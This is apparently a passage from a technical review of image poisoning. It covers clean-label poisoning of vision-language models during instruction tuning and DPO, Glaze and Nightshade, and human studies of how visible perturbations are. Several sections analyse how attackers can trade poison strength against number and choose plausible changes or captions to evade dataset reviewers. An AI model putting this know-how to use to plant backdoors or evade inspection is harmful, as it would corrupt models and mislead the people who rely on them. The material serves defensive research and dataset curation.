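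The training setup matters as much as the poisoning method. Jian and Yang took their pictures of Trump and Biden from Shadowcast, so the two papers' results can be compared almost directly. Feature collision at 8/255 succeeded over 95% of the time with 1.4% poisoned data during instruction tuning, but only 12.5% of the time with 2% during DPO. Jian and Yang suggest that preferences between answers involve finer distinctions than class labels do. The papers also used different models, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the training method.

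Feature collision depends heavily on whether the encoder changes during training. In Shadowcast's setup, the vision encoder is frozen during training, so the finished model uses the same features that the attacker matched. Duan and colleagues exploit the same property in reward models, many of which have a frozen encoder. If training changed the encoder, the features of the poison and its target could become less similar, and the attacker might need a closer match or more poisons to compensate.

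An attacker who knows the victim's encoder can also manage with a smaller budget. Shadowcast lost strength when Xu and colleagues built the poisons with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 and trained LLaVA-1.5 on them. Success still generally rose with the number of poisons, except on the junk-food task with MiniGPT-v2, so an attacker who lacks the encoder can often make up some of the loss by adding more poisons. Needing the encoder is a modest obstacle in practice, because many developers build on encoders that anyone can download.

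A larger input probably helps the attacker too. LLaVA's encoder takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, while those of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP take 224 × 224, so an attacker on LLaVA has 2.25 times as many values to change. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest this as a reason their attack did better on LLaVA when it targeted only the encoder's first layer. But they didn't test the same encoder at two input sizes.

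Researchers have studied the number of poisons more than any other substitute. In Shadowcast, going from 30 to 50 poisons raised success on the Trump photographs from over 60% to over 95%. Duan and colleagues varied the share of poisons from 0.5% to 2.5% in a version of the attack that also controlled the labels. At 2%, the reward model's preference for the attacker's concept was close to complete.

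Jian and Yang also derive how strength and number trade against each other. Let ψ_p be the average push that a poison gives the model towards the wrong answer at the start of training, ψ_c the average push from a clean example, and κ the push that guarantees a reversal of the model's preference. The guarantee then holds if the ratio ρ of poisons to clean examples satisfies

$$\rho > \frac{\kappa-\psi_c}{\psi_p-\kappa}.$$

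If clean examples push in neither direction (ψ_c = 0) and κ is 1, an attacker using poisons with a strength of 51 needs 2% as many poisons as clean examples. If a smaller perturbation budget halved the strength to 25.5, the attacker would need 4.1%, or about twice as many. For strong poisons, the number needed is nearly inversely proportional to their strength. It rises much faster as the strength approaches κ, and below κ the formula offers no guarantee for any number of poisons.

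The result assumes a simple form of training and gives a sufficient condition, so an attack may succeed with fewer poisons than the formula requires. It also doesn't specify how ψ_p depends on ε, which has to be measured experimentally. Jian and Yang varied the share of poisons from 1% to 8%, but their main results cover only one perturbation budget.

### Strength against ε is not strength against detection

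Poisoning papers usually report PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS alongside the perturbation budget as evidence of stealth. Jian and Yang report a PSNR of about 34 dB, only 4 dB above the minimum that a limit of 8/255 guarantees. Their typical change is about 5 levels per pixel value, at the lower end of the range of 5 to 8 that Liu and colleagues consider noticeable. They still call the perturbations imperceptible. They also used an AI model, GPT-6-luna, to compare the original and poisoned images, but the comparison tested whether the meaning of the picture had survived, so an image with heavy, obvious noise could pass.

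*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* is more careful with similar numbers. At the same 8/255, its mean SSIM is 0.892, within the range of 0.870 to 0.897 in Jian and Yang's three tasks, and its LPIPS is lower (0.067, against 0.147 to 0.244). It notes that close inspection reveals the change in a minority of images, and makes "no claim of invisibility". It compares the perturbation with a two-pixel crop followed by resizing, which has an LPIPS of 0.074. This comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because people can recognise noise without the original but can't tell that two pixels are missing from a cropped picture they see on its own.

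A curator needs to know how much harm an attacker can do with poisons that people would miss. A plot of success against ε doesn't show this, because visibility at the same ε depends on the picture and the attack. For example, two methods might both reach 90% success, one at 4/255 and the other at 8/255. People might find the first method's poisons just as easily if its noise were coarser or its pictures plainer, even though it would look stealthier on the plot.

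Duan and colleagues found that their feature match stopped improving at about 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka's participants, who had seen examples of the noise, flagged most of the bird photographs at 4/255 and above. If both results held for the same images, the attack would reach full strength only after the poisons had become visible to someone who knew what to look for. This comparison is rough because the studies used different pictures and perturbations. A less suspicious reviewer would also flag fewer of the images.

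*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks* comes closest to measuring both visibility and attack strength, although it attacks models that are already trained. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 raised the attack's success rate by 25 percentage points and roughly doubled observers' sensitivity (d′). Two budgets are too few to draw a curve, but researchers could adapt the design to poisoning by building poisons at several budgets, training a model on each set, and asking people to judge the same poisons mixed with clean images. Plotting success against d′ would then allow a fair comparison between methods that use different norms, or between a method with a pixel limit and Nightshade, which uses an LPIPS limit.

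That experiment should also vary the number of poisons. An attacker could halve ε and double the number of poisons, which would make each one harder to see but give reviewers twice as many chances to find one. If people flag 60% of poisons at the larger budget and 20% at the smaller, a reviewer who examined every image would flag 30 out of 50 strong poisons but only 20 out of 100 weak ones, so the attacker would be better hidden with more poisons. If the smaller budget lowered the rate only to 40%, the reviewer would flag 40 out of 100, and the attacker would be better hidden with fewer, stronger ones. Xu and colleagues and Jian and Yang report how attack success varies with the number of poisons at one budget, and Duan and colleagues varied the number and the budget separately, so none of these results show which case is more realistic.

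## Visible noise in Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs from the Glaze Project, a research team at the University of Chicago. Artists run the programs on their own pictures before posting them online, so that image generators trained on those pictures learn something false. These artists face the same trade-off between visibility and strength as any other poisoner, but they also care how the picture looks and can compare it with the original.

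### What the programs do to a picture

Glaze defends against style mimicry, in which someone downloads an artist's work and fine-tunes an existing image generator by training it further on those pictures. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this can take as few as 20 works and under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

Glaze first picks a target style, such as Van Gogh's, that a model represents quite differently from the artist's own. A style-transfer model then repaints the artwork in that style while keeping the subject and layout. Finally, Glaze searches for a perturbation δ, which the paper calls a cloak, that gives the original artwork x nearly the same features as the repainted version x_T:

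$$\min_\delta\ \|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x_T)\|_2^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x)-p,\ 0\big).$$

Φ turns a picture into features, p is the perturbation budget, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. This is feature collision with a target that shows the same scene as the original, so their features differ mainly in style and little of the perturbation goes toward changing shapes or positions. Shan and colleagues also adapted Fawkes, a tool for hiding faces from facial recognition, with the same LPIPS budget. Artists rated its protection as successful 41% of the time, compared with over 93% for Glaze.

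The last term of the formula is zero until LPIPS reaches p, so it does nothing to keep the perturbation well below the limit. The limit is also soft, meaning the program can exceed it if that lowers the feature distance enough. For example, exceeding it by 0.01 to lower the feature distance by 0.5 would increase the total only if α were above 50. Unlike an L-infinity budget, the formula also doesn't cap the change to any single pixel.

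Shan and colleagues argue that shifting an image generator's features takes a larger perturbation than shifting a classifier's, because the generator's features retain enough detail to reconstruct a picture. But Glaze may need only a partial shift, which takes less noise, to spoil the imitation, since the generator then produces a blend of the artist's style and the target style.

Nightshade targets the subject of a picture instead of its style. The Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide* gives the example of an artist who tags a picture of a car as "car" and uses the program to make it look like a cow to a model. A model trained on enough of these pictures learns that a car has four legs and a tail. The caption still matches what people see, so this is a clean-label poison. According to the guide, users should choose one word for the main object and put it in the caption or near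 the image, because the model has to connect the word with the altered features.

Glaze's experiments used an LPIPS limit of 0.05, and the figure usually quoted for Nightshade is about 0.07. Neither limit converts into a fixed number of brightness levels, because published LPIPS averages for noise at 8/255 include some above and some below both limits.

### How the developers settled on 0.05

Shan and colleagues showed each of 1,156 artists three randomly chosen pairs of images, each with an original artwork beside its cloaked version. They asked whether the artist would be willing to post the cloaked version on a personal website instead of the original. In a separate task, participants compared imitations with an artist's real work and rated how well Glaze had protected the style. The table combines the two sets of answers.

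| LPIPS budget | Willing or very willing to post | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|---|
| No cloak | not asked | 4.6% |
| 0.03 | 94.3% | not reported |
| 0.05 | over 92% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | shown only in a chart | 95.9% |
| 0.2 | about 33% | 96.1% |

They chose 0.05 because most artists accepted it. The protection ratings support not going higher, since quadrupling the budget to 0.2 added less than three percentage points of protection and reduced artists' willingness by about 60 points. The case against going lower is weaker. Artists were only slightly happier with 0.03, but without a protection rate at that level, it is unclear how much protection they would have lost.

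The paper's introduction summarises the result as 92% of artists finding the perturbations small enough not to disrupt the value of their art, but the survey asked only whether they would be willing to post the cloaked work. An artist who can see the noise and dislikes it, but fears theft more, would still answer "willing", as some participants did. One wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection." Shan and colleagues describe the cloaks at 0.2 as clearly visible, yet a third of the artists would have posted them. More than 80% said they already degraded their online pictures in other ways, such as adding watermarks or reducing resolution. The survey is therefore good evidence of what artists would tolerate in 2023, but not of whether they could see the noise. The paper calls the cloaks "barely perceptible" in some places and "imperceptible" in others.

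The choice of participants probably raised the tolerance further. Professional artists working with the developers shared the survey with their communities, and 97% of the participants expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security. But artists have trained eyes and may be harder to please than the public. They also judged randomly chosen works, and may be less tolerant of noise on their own.

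The kind of art shown also matters. The paper's test collection consisted of works by four current artists and 195 historical ones, including Monet and Van Gogh. If the survey pairs came from that collection, most were probably paintings with visible brushwork, where noise is relatively easy to hide. A survey using only comics or line drawings could have led to a different limit.

There is no sign that any of the pairs were identical. The ratings of protection did have a control, because people also rated uncloaked art. They credited Glaze with protecting its style 4.6% of the time, though Glaze had done nothing. A similar control for the posting question would have shown how many artists refuse any altered copy on principle. At 0.03, 5.7% were unwilling to post, and some of them may have been objecting to alteration itself more than to the noise.

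### What artists object to

The Glaze Project's page on how Glaze works says a glazed picture appears unchanged to human eyes. Scientific American called the changes made by both tools unobtrusive to people. The illustrators' blog Muddy Colors wrote, a little more cautiously, that Glaze 2.0 usually doesn't affect how a piece looks on a computer screen.

Some users disagree. In the forum thread *Anyone willing to share their opinions on the output of nightshade/glaze*, an artist who posts showcases of Live2D models (drawings prepared for animation) complained that the output ruined the detail, and wondered about putting the clean, high-quality versions behind a paid subscription. The free copies would then serve as advertising for the paid ones, so the noise would hurt the artist's business in a way the survey didn't measure.

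Glaze's developers warn that its changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, though the same page describes the pictures as unchanged to human eyes. Creative Bloq's *It's a watershed moment* quotes almost the same warning from the Nightshade team.

None of these sources measures how common the complaints are, but they are compatible with the survey. Artists had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, according to Shan and colleagues. The number of users may differ from the number of downloads, but if 8% of 740,000 users found the noise unacceptable, nearly 60,000 would be dissatisfied, enough to account for many forum complaints.

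Masking explains the pattern in the warnings, because it is weak on flat colour, clean outlines and smooth gradients. In line art, any mottling beside a line can look like a smudge, and an artist who has blended a gradient by hand knows it should have no grain.

LPIPS does not seem to match what people see. The developers' warning suggests that, at least with the limits in their software, a cloak with a score of 0.05 is not equally visible on a cartoon and on an oil painting. One reason may be that LPIPS averages over positions. If a plain background fills a fifth of a picture and has a local score of 0.13, while the rest has 0.03, the whole picture scores 0.05, even though a viewer who looks at the background sees the part with 0.13.

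The way Glaze works may add to the problem. A cloak that pulls a cartoon's features towards Van Gogh's has to imitate whatever the model associates with his paintings, which probably includes brushwork. A few extra strokes would blend into an oil painting but stand out on a drawing made of flat colour. This would explain why people describe patterns and lost detail as well as graininess, although none of the sources tests this explanation.

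### Settings, warnings and later versions

Both programs let the artist choose an intensity, which is the developers' most direct response to complaints about visible noise. According to the Nightshade guide, a higher intensity makes the poison stronger and generally makes the change more visible. A second setting, render quality, controls how long the program searches. According to a community guide, Anti-AIS Organization's *Glaze Download and Use Instructions*, higher render quality can also introduce slight visible changes. That would make sense if short searches end before the cloak reaches its perturbation limit. On WebGlaze, the browser version for artists without a suitable computer, the Glaze Project fixes the render time at medium and lets users set only the intensity.

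Lowering Glaze's intensity may leave the artist's own style open to imitation, as the community guide also warns. A weaker Nightshade poison does the artist no personal harm, because its purpose is to damage the model. The Nightshade team gave this as its reason for including a low setting for people who put appearance first. Many artists could in principle make up for weak poisons by contributing more of them.

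An artist who wants the effects of both Glaze and Nightshade has to run both programs. The Glaze Project's *Download Nightshade* (2024) recommends running Nightshade first and Glaze second, and warns that visible artifacts may increase. If each program measures its change from the picture it receives, Glaze's limit applies to the Nightshaded version, so the finished picture can differ from the original by more than either limit allows. The page mentions that a combined tool is in testing. It also advises artists whose style might attract imitators not to post pictures treated only with Nightshade.

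The developers have revised Glaze several times with appearance in mind. Thacker (2023) reported on the trade site CG Channel that version 1.0, released in June 2023, concentrated its changes in areas where they have less visual impact and should work better on comics, manga and anime. This is similar to the entropy-based attack, which changes only busy areas. Concentrating the changes helps less when a drawing is flat throughout, because no area hides the noise much better than another. Conference slides by Shan (2023) still listed "less artifacts" as a planned improvement.

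According to Softpedia's *Glaze Changelog* (2024), a bug in version 1.1 left significantly more artifacts on images, and version 1.1.1 fixed it in February 2024. Glaze 2.0 followed that spring. CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0* reported that the new version's changes to images were less visible and its protection significantly more robust, particularly for smooth art such as anime. Release notes copied by Softpedia also list a fix for "non-convergent patch artifacts", presumably areas where the search had not finished.

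An independent test by Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr found the opposite. They tried Glaze 2.0 at its highest protection setting on a cartoonist's work, with the artist's permission. They reported, in findings republished in HackerNoon's *New Glaze 2.0 Tool Still Fails to Stop AI From Copying Artwork*, that the new version introduced more visible perturbations across the whole image. Both accounts could be right, because the developers may have had typical settings and a range of styles in mind, while this test combined the strongest setting with the kind of art on which noise is most visible. Adding more noise is also the easiest way to make the protection more robust on smooth art. The testers described the program's parameters as unknown, so users cannot tell which intensity corresponds to the 0.05 in the survey, or whether the strongest setting in one version matches the strongest in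 the next.

The Glaze Project's home page, *Glaze and Nightshade*, offered Glaze 2.2 for Windows in September 2026. The announcement for that version mentions support for newer Nvidia graphics cards but no visual improvement. Version 2.1 had fixed bugs and increased resistance to a removal attack. Nightshade's download page still listed version 1.0 for Windows and 1.0.2 for Macs in May 2026, both from early 2024. The project sends artists with Macs or older PCs to WebGlaze. In July 2026 it still warned about flat colours and smooth backgrounds, though it said Glaze 2.0 had made "great strides" there.

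Hönig and colleagues, among others, have published removal studies that cast doubt on how durable the protection is, which makes visible noise harder to justify. The Glaze Project replied that a tool can be worth using even if somebody eventually breaks it, as with virus scanners and spam filters, and that artists can glaze their pictures again after an update. It also conceded that the protection is easier to remove from smooth, flat styles. Noise is most visible in those styles, so the artists who see the most of it may also get the least lasting protection.

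### The artist's standard and the reviewer's

Artists examine their own glazed pictures more closely than most viewers would. They know the original in detail, compare the two versions side by side, and zoom in as part of their job. Because the picture carries their name, they can find a visible change unacceptable even if it is hard to describe.

Someone who comes across the picture online sees only the altered copy. Such a viewer can spot changes more easily in a photograph than in art, because most people know what skin or a clear sky looks like in a photograph. In art, grain could be the weave of a canvas, and mottled colour could be watercolour or a digital brush. An oil painting altered with Glaze may therefore look ordinary to a stranger even though its painter could point out the changes. A flat cartoon hides the changes less well, although a viewer might still blame mottling on heavy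 JPEG compression.

The artist's standard determines whether people will use the tool, while the reviewer's standard matters when somebody checks pictures before training on them. Being noticed at that stage has different consequences for Glaze and Nightshade. Glaze's designers assumed that mimics would know about it. If a mimic recognises glazed pictures and throws them away, the artist's style stays out of the model, as the artist wanted. The danger is that the mimic will try to remove the cloak instead.

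Nightshade depends much more than Glaze on passing inspection, because a poisoned image does no damage to the model if trainers discard it. Its guide tells artists not to mark their pictures as Nightshaded in social media posts or galleries, since model trainers could then easily find and filter them. Visible noise could also alert an attentive reviewer. Even then the artist benefits, because the trainer doesn't use the rejected picture.

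Shan and colleagues tested an automatic version of this check. They gave a detector 20 original works by an artist, much as an inspector might have similar clean images, and tested whether it could pick out glazed works by the same artist. It found fewer than 53% of the glazed works, and fewer than 65% of the works it flagged were really glazed. If half the test works were glazed, d′ was at most about 0.6. The detector compared features from a neural network, and a person looking for odd texture in flat areas might do better. The result still shows how much the two standards can differ, since an artist comparing the copy with the original might reject some of the same pictures at a glance.

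## Changes that are visible but look ordinary

A stranger may accept an oil painting altered with Glaze because the changes could be brushwork. Some attackers plan for this kind of acceptance, choosing changes that people will see but have no reason to question, without trying to keep them small. These changes are called unrestricted perturbations because no pixel norm limits them.

### What the viewer sees

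Colour is the easiest property to change without arousing suspicion. One of the attacks that Liu and colleagues rebuilt uses Instagram's Nashville filter as its backdoor trigger, so a poisoned photograph just looks warm and faded. SemanticAdv randomly shifts the hue and saturation of a whole picture until the classifier mislabels it, which leaves an overall tint.

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, introduced a more selective attack called cAdv. It converts a photograph to greyscale and recolours it with a neural network. The network takes hints about the right colour at certain points, and the attacker adjusts these hints until the classifier makes the desired mistake. To keep the result believable, cAdv takes true colours from regions where only one colour is plausible, such as a grey road, and lets colours vary more where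 many are plausible, such as on an umbrella. When Bhattad and colleagues dropped these safeguards and altered the colouring network, a road turned blue and the classifier mistook the car on it for a tench, a kind of fish.

They also attacked an image-captioning model, which turns pictures into text much as a vision-language model does. In one example, recolouring a street scene changed "stop sign" in the caption to "cat sitting". In others, they replaced only the second word of the caption with "dog". They report no visible artefacts in these pictures but did not test them on people.

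Warping shifts parts of an image slightly without recolouring them. WaNet, another backdoor that Liu and colleagues rebuilt, stretches and squeezes the image as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. A viewer might see a door frame that is not quite straight.

Other triggers imitate the conditions in which a photo was taken. A ramp signal makes the picture gradually brighter from one side to the other, like uneven lighting. A reflection trigger lays a faint second scene over the first, as if the photo had been taken through a window. Liu and colleagues did not test reflections, but they tested a cartoon character blended faintly over the whole picture. The blending is similar, but viewers have no obvious explanation for a faint cartoon over a photo of a truck.

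A trigger can also be an everyday object, such as a sticker on a road sign or an accessory someone wears. If the object was there when the camera took the picture, there is no edit to find. Liu and colleagues used a mug, but they pasted it in digitally, so its lighting, size or position could look wrong. If an attacker trained a vision-language model to misdescribe any scene containing a certain mug, using photographs of the mug on real desks would make the attack harder to detect.

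### With the original and without it

The table shows how often the students in the study by Liu and colleagues flagged each kind of change in the three viewing conditions.

| Change | Beside the original | With similar clean images | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram-style filter | 98.6% | 33–39% | 33–39% |
| Slight warping | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| Six whole-image changes, average | 72.9% | about 50% | 53.7% |
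| Five patches, average | 92.7% | 89.0% | 89–92% |
| No change | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |

Most people accepted the filtered pictures when shown them without the originals, though almost everyone noticed the filter in a side-by-side comparison. Some of the flags on filtered pictures probably came from general suspicion, since students also flagged some unaltered images. Sensitivity to the filter (d′) falls from about 3.8 beside the original to between 0.7 and 0.9 with clean images for reference, and to between 0.3 and 0.4 with no reference images. These values rely on false-alarm rates averaged over six very different collections, so only the size of the drop is reliable.

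Warping is different because it was already hard to see in the paired test. Without the original, students flagged warped pictures only 5 to 9 percentage points more often than unaltered ones, a d′ of 0.2 to 0.3. The rise in the flagging rate for warped pictures, from 17.8% with the original to 32.6% without it, therefore reflects a greater readiness to flag any picture, not better detection of warping.

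Patches were conspicuous in all three conditions. People can tell without seeing the original that a black-and-white square doesn't belong on a photograph of a bird. One of the five patches was a mug, so even a familiar object is apparently conspicuous if it looks pasted on, although the averages don't show how noticeable the mug was by itself. Small patches were less noticeable on the larger ImageNet photographs.

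Pixel measures give almost the reverse ranking. The filter changed pixel values by 49 levels on average, for a PSNR of 12.6 dB. One of the patches, a square designed to excite particular units in the network, changed values by only 5.4 levels on average and had a PSNR of 19.0 dB. By either measure, the filter should have been easier to catch, but students flagged the square about 99% of the time in every condition.

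A filter changes every pixel substantially, but it applies the same rule everywhere, so similar neighbouring pixels stay similar and no new edges appear. Without the original for comparison, a reviewer sees only an ordinary filtered photograph. LPIPS also fails to capture this, rating the filter (0.083) as a larger change than the square (0.072).

### Asking whether a picture has been edited

Those results suggest that unrestricted attacks can fool human reviewers. *SCOOTER* tested that claim on a larger scale, with 346 participants recruited through Prolific, and found much weaker support for it.

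The study covered three recolouring attacks (SemanticAdv, cAdv and Natural Color Fool) and three diffusion-based ones (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA). Natural Color Fool gives each part of a scene colours typical of such scenes. All six attacks targeted a classifier made robust to L-infinity perturbations of 4/255, and participants saw only the altered images that fooled it.

Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six practice pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by one of the attacks, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The photographs were assigned at random, so people would rarely see both the real and altered versions of a photograph.

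To pass, an attack had to produce images that people rated as about equally real as unaltered photographs. If R is a person's rating, x a real photograph and x′ an altered one, the requirement is

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R(x)]\,\big|\le 0.2.$$

An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because a small or careless study can fail to detect even a large difference. *SCOOTER* instead uses an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the averages differ by more than 0.2 and requires the data to rule that out in both directions. The researchers chose this margin after repeatedly drawing groups of 50 participants from the first three experiments and measuring how much the average rating of real photographs varied. The margin therefore reflects normal variation between groups of raters, not a measured threshold of perception.

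All six attacks failed.

| Attack | Attempts that fooled the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

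The exact margin hardly matters, because even the smallest gap is more than five times as large. Stricter rules for excluding inattentive participants also barely changed the averages in the three colour experiments, by 0.04 points at most.

The flaws were often easy to describe. Natural Color Fool spread strong colour over the whole picture, in one case turning a lizard's surroundings an unrealistic red. cAdv left distinct patches of colour. DiffAttack produced textures that were too smooth and garbled any writing in the scene. ACA redrew the picture so freely that the result only vaguely resembled the original. AdvPP mostly sharpened edges and deformed parts of the background, which people found harder to judge.

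AdvPP and ACA also made people doubt the real photographs. Average ratings for those fell to 0.59 and 0.72, compared with 0.92 or more in the other experiments, and participants spent over eight seconds on each image instead of about six. Someone checking a dataset that contains subtle edits may therefore reject more clean pictures. This is a good reason to report the gap between the average ratings of real and altered images, not only the rating of the altered ones.

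The attacks that beat the hardened classifier most often tended to look the least real, which suggests a trade-off. The researchers, however, conclude that an attack's success against the classifier does not correlate with how convincing it looks. Across the seven attacks they tested, the rank correlation between success and average rating is −0.89, though seven attacks are too few to estimate the relationship precisely. They later tested the seventh, GA-DMI-FSA, on another 50 people. It fooled the classifier on only 3.6% of attempts, and its images had an average rating of −0.52, level with AdvPP, the most convincing of the original six.

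*SCOOTER*'s finding contradicts the results for the Instagram filter less directly than it seems to, because participants in the two studies answered different questions. Liu and colleagues asked whether a picture looked benign or suspicious. *SCOOTER* instructed participants to count a picture as modified if it had an Instagram filter, unnatural colours or unusually sharp edges. Someone who recognised a filter but didn't find it suspicious could call the picture benign in the first study but would have to rate it as modified in the second. Participants in the second study also knew that they were looking for edits, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. The study shows that people can recognise these six kinds of editing when asked to, but not how many of the pictures they would have removed from a dataset.

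### GPT-4o as a cheaper judge

A full *SCOOTER* study of one attack costs about £215 ($293), so the researchers gave the same task to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, with a prompt based on the participants' instructions. It rated all 2,966 real photographs and 6,924 altered ones, each in a separate request, at a cost of about $4.90 per 2,966 images.

GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the real photographs positively, with an average rating of 1.81. The last two columns of the table show how much lower the average rating was for the altered images.

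| Attack | Altered images that GPT-4o rated as modified | GPT-4o's average rating | Gap for GPT-4o | Gap for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 0.50 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 61.4% | −0.63 | 2.44 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 89.1% | −0.91 | 2.71 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | −1.41 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 94.7% | −1.50 | 3.31 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | −1.51 | 3.32 | 2.39 |

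GPT-4o detected about nine in ten images from four of the attacks but missed most of those from AdvPP, which people also found hardest to detect. A researcher who treated a positive average rating from GPT-4o as a pass would have approved AdvPP, even though people on average rated its images as modified.

The gap between ratings of real and altered images is more useful than the raw ratings. GPT-4o gave higher ratings than people did to both real photographs and AdvPP's images, but its ratings of the two still differed by 1.31 points. Ranking the six attacks by gap gives nearly the same order for GPT-4o as for people, with a rank correlation of 0.83. A cheap first test could therefore compare the model's ratings of altered and real images and drop any attack with a large gap. A small gap would not be enough to call an attack convincing, since nobody has established what gap for GPT-4o corresponds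 to 0.2 for people. Newer models may also give different results.

### Two verdicts on one recolouring attack

People judged cAdv images in both *SCOOTER* and a study by cAdv's creators, with opposite results. The creators, Bhattad and colleagues, showed Mechanical Turk workers an altered and an unaltered picture together and asked which was realistic. Workers who couldn't tell the two apart would choose the altered one half the time, for a score of 0.5. The four versions of cAdv scored between 0.427 and 0.476, and the paper concludes from the highest score that workers had a hard time telling the images apart. The version with the settings used in *SCOOTER* scored 0.473.

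The two results are far apart when converted to d′. A score of 0.473 in a choice between two images corresponds to a d′ of about 0.1. In *SCOOTER*, the gap for cAdv was about 2.5 times the typical spread of the ratings, or roughly a d′ of 2.5. At that sensitivity, people choosing between two images would have preferred the altered one only about 4% of the time.

The task explains part of this difference. Each pair appeared for only three seconds, and at least 400 of the 600 different pairs combined different photographs, because there were only 200 altered pictures and their 200 originals. The workers' choices depended heavily on the subject. They preferred the altered picture 65% of the time when it belonged to the merganser class (a kind of duck) but only 30% when it belonged to the photocopier class. Ordinary noise attacks showed much the same pattern, which suggests that many workers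 were choosing the nicer picture. Such choices can pull the average towards 0.5 even if the edits are visible.

Careless answers, which made Liu and colleagues abandon Mechanical Turk, would have the same effect. The only quality controls the paper describes are limiting workers to five rounds and ignoring anyone who finished in under 30 seconds.

One comparison in the paper shows how insensitive the test was. Bhattad and colleagues included a much stronger version of an ordinary noise attack, whose largest change averaged 0.347, or about 88 levels. Workers still chose the noisy picture as the realistic one 33% of the time. Most participants in the bird experiment could see noise a tenth as strong. A score near 0.5 on this test is therefore weak evidence that a change looks natural.

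But the same comparison suggests that the task can't be the whole explanation. On the same test, cAdv's pictures scored well above the strong noise, so they probably did look fairly natural. The pictures in *SCOOTER* may have been worse. *SCOOTER* notes that the colour patches are less pronounced in the original paper's examples than in its own images. It suggests that the original examples may be a favourable selection, or that its hardened classifier may have required larger changes.

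cAdv produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer 99.8% of the time against an ordinary network, but it produced any wrong answer at all only 30.8% of the time against the hardened one. *SCOOTER* also selected photographs that the hardened classifier recognised with high confidence, which made the attack harder still.

Matching settings don't guarantee equally strong changes, either. Both studies used 50 colour hints and the same division of the picture into regions, but these settings don't limit how much the colours can change. The attack keeps adjusting colours until the classifier gives the wrong answer, so it may have to change them more to fool a more resistant classifier. Bhattad and colleagues' results show a similar trade-off. Taking hints from more regions raised the preference score from 0.427 to 0.476, but the share of images that still fooled the classifier after JPEG compression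 fell from 52% to 38%.

No published comparison separates these explanations. The simplest test would be to make cAdv images against an ordinary classifier and have people rate them under the *SCOOTER* procedure. The original crowd test would be the correct explanation if the average rating stayed near −1.7, and the classifier would be the correct one if the rating rose towards the average for real photographs.

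### What makes a visible change unsuspicious

A change is plausible if something ordinary could have caused it. A warm tint could come from a filter or a light bulb, and an umbrella can be any colour. A patch of purple on a grey road has no such explanation, which is why cAdv is designed to keep the colours of roads unchanged.

How plausible a change looks also depends on the rest of the dataset. Suppose 100 of a dataset's 100,000 images are poisons with the same warm filter, and one in ten of the clean images has a similar filter. A reviewer who pulls out every filtered image gets about 10,000, of which 1% are poisoned. If the poisons instead carry an equally visible black-and-white square, and only ten clean images have anything like it, 91% of the images the reviewer pulls out are poisoned.

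Real collections contain many such flaws. *SCOOTER* took its photographs from ImageNet and aimed for three clean ones in each of the 1,000 categories. In 553 categories, it cropped or replaced some of the first choices or used fewer photographs, mainly because of watermarks, coloured borders, filters, collages and similar problems. Participants therefore compared the altered images with an unusually clean set of photographs. A tinted or oversharpened picture would probably have stood out less against the original collection.

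The caption also has to match the altered image. If a red umbrella is recoloured blue, the change looks ordinary with the caption "a woman with an umbrella" but not with "a woman with a red umbrella". A caption can even help the attacker by explaining the flaw, for example by calling a faded picture "vintage" or saying that the photographer took it through a shop window.

The students in Liu and colleagues' study saw no labels, so the results don't show whether people would notice a wrong one. The original Instagram filter and WaNet attacks give poisoned training images the attacker's chosen label, so they are not clean-label attacks. A filtered photograph of a truck might be labelled "bird", and the label alone would reveal the tampering. The low detection rates for filters and warping therefore apply to poisoned training data only if the attack also works with correct labels, as the ramp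 signal does.

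## What reviewers of large image datasets can inspect

Someone has to open an image to notice the noise in a clean-label poison, but software makes nearly all the decisions about which images to keep in the largest datasets. People look at images in smaller datasets, but usually to check something other than the pixels.

### Who looks at training images

ImageNet dates from a time when people looked at every image. According to Liu and colleagues, annotators sorted the 1.35 million images in its competition version into 1,000 categories by hand. An annotator deciding whether a photograph shows a tench has no reason to reject a photograph of a real tench because it has faint grain. Annotators also mislabel images. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong.

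Nobody could have labelled LAION-5B this way. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a collection of links to web images, each paired with its alt text (the description that a web page attaches to an image). The curators took these pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), they then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to discard about 90% of the remaining pairs. Other software scored each image for watermarks and for unsafe content, including sexual content, and marked 3% as unsafe. Neither CLIP nor this software would flag a poisoned photograph of a politician with an accurate caption.

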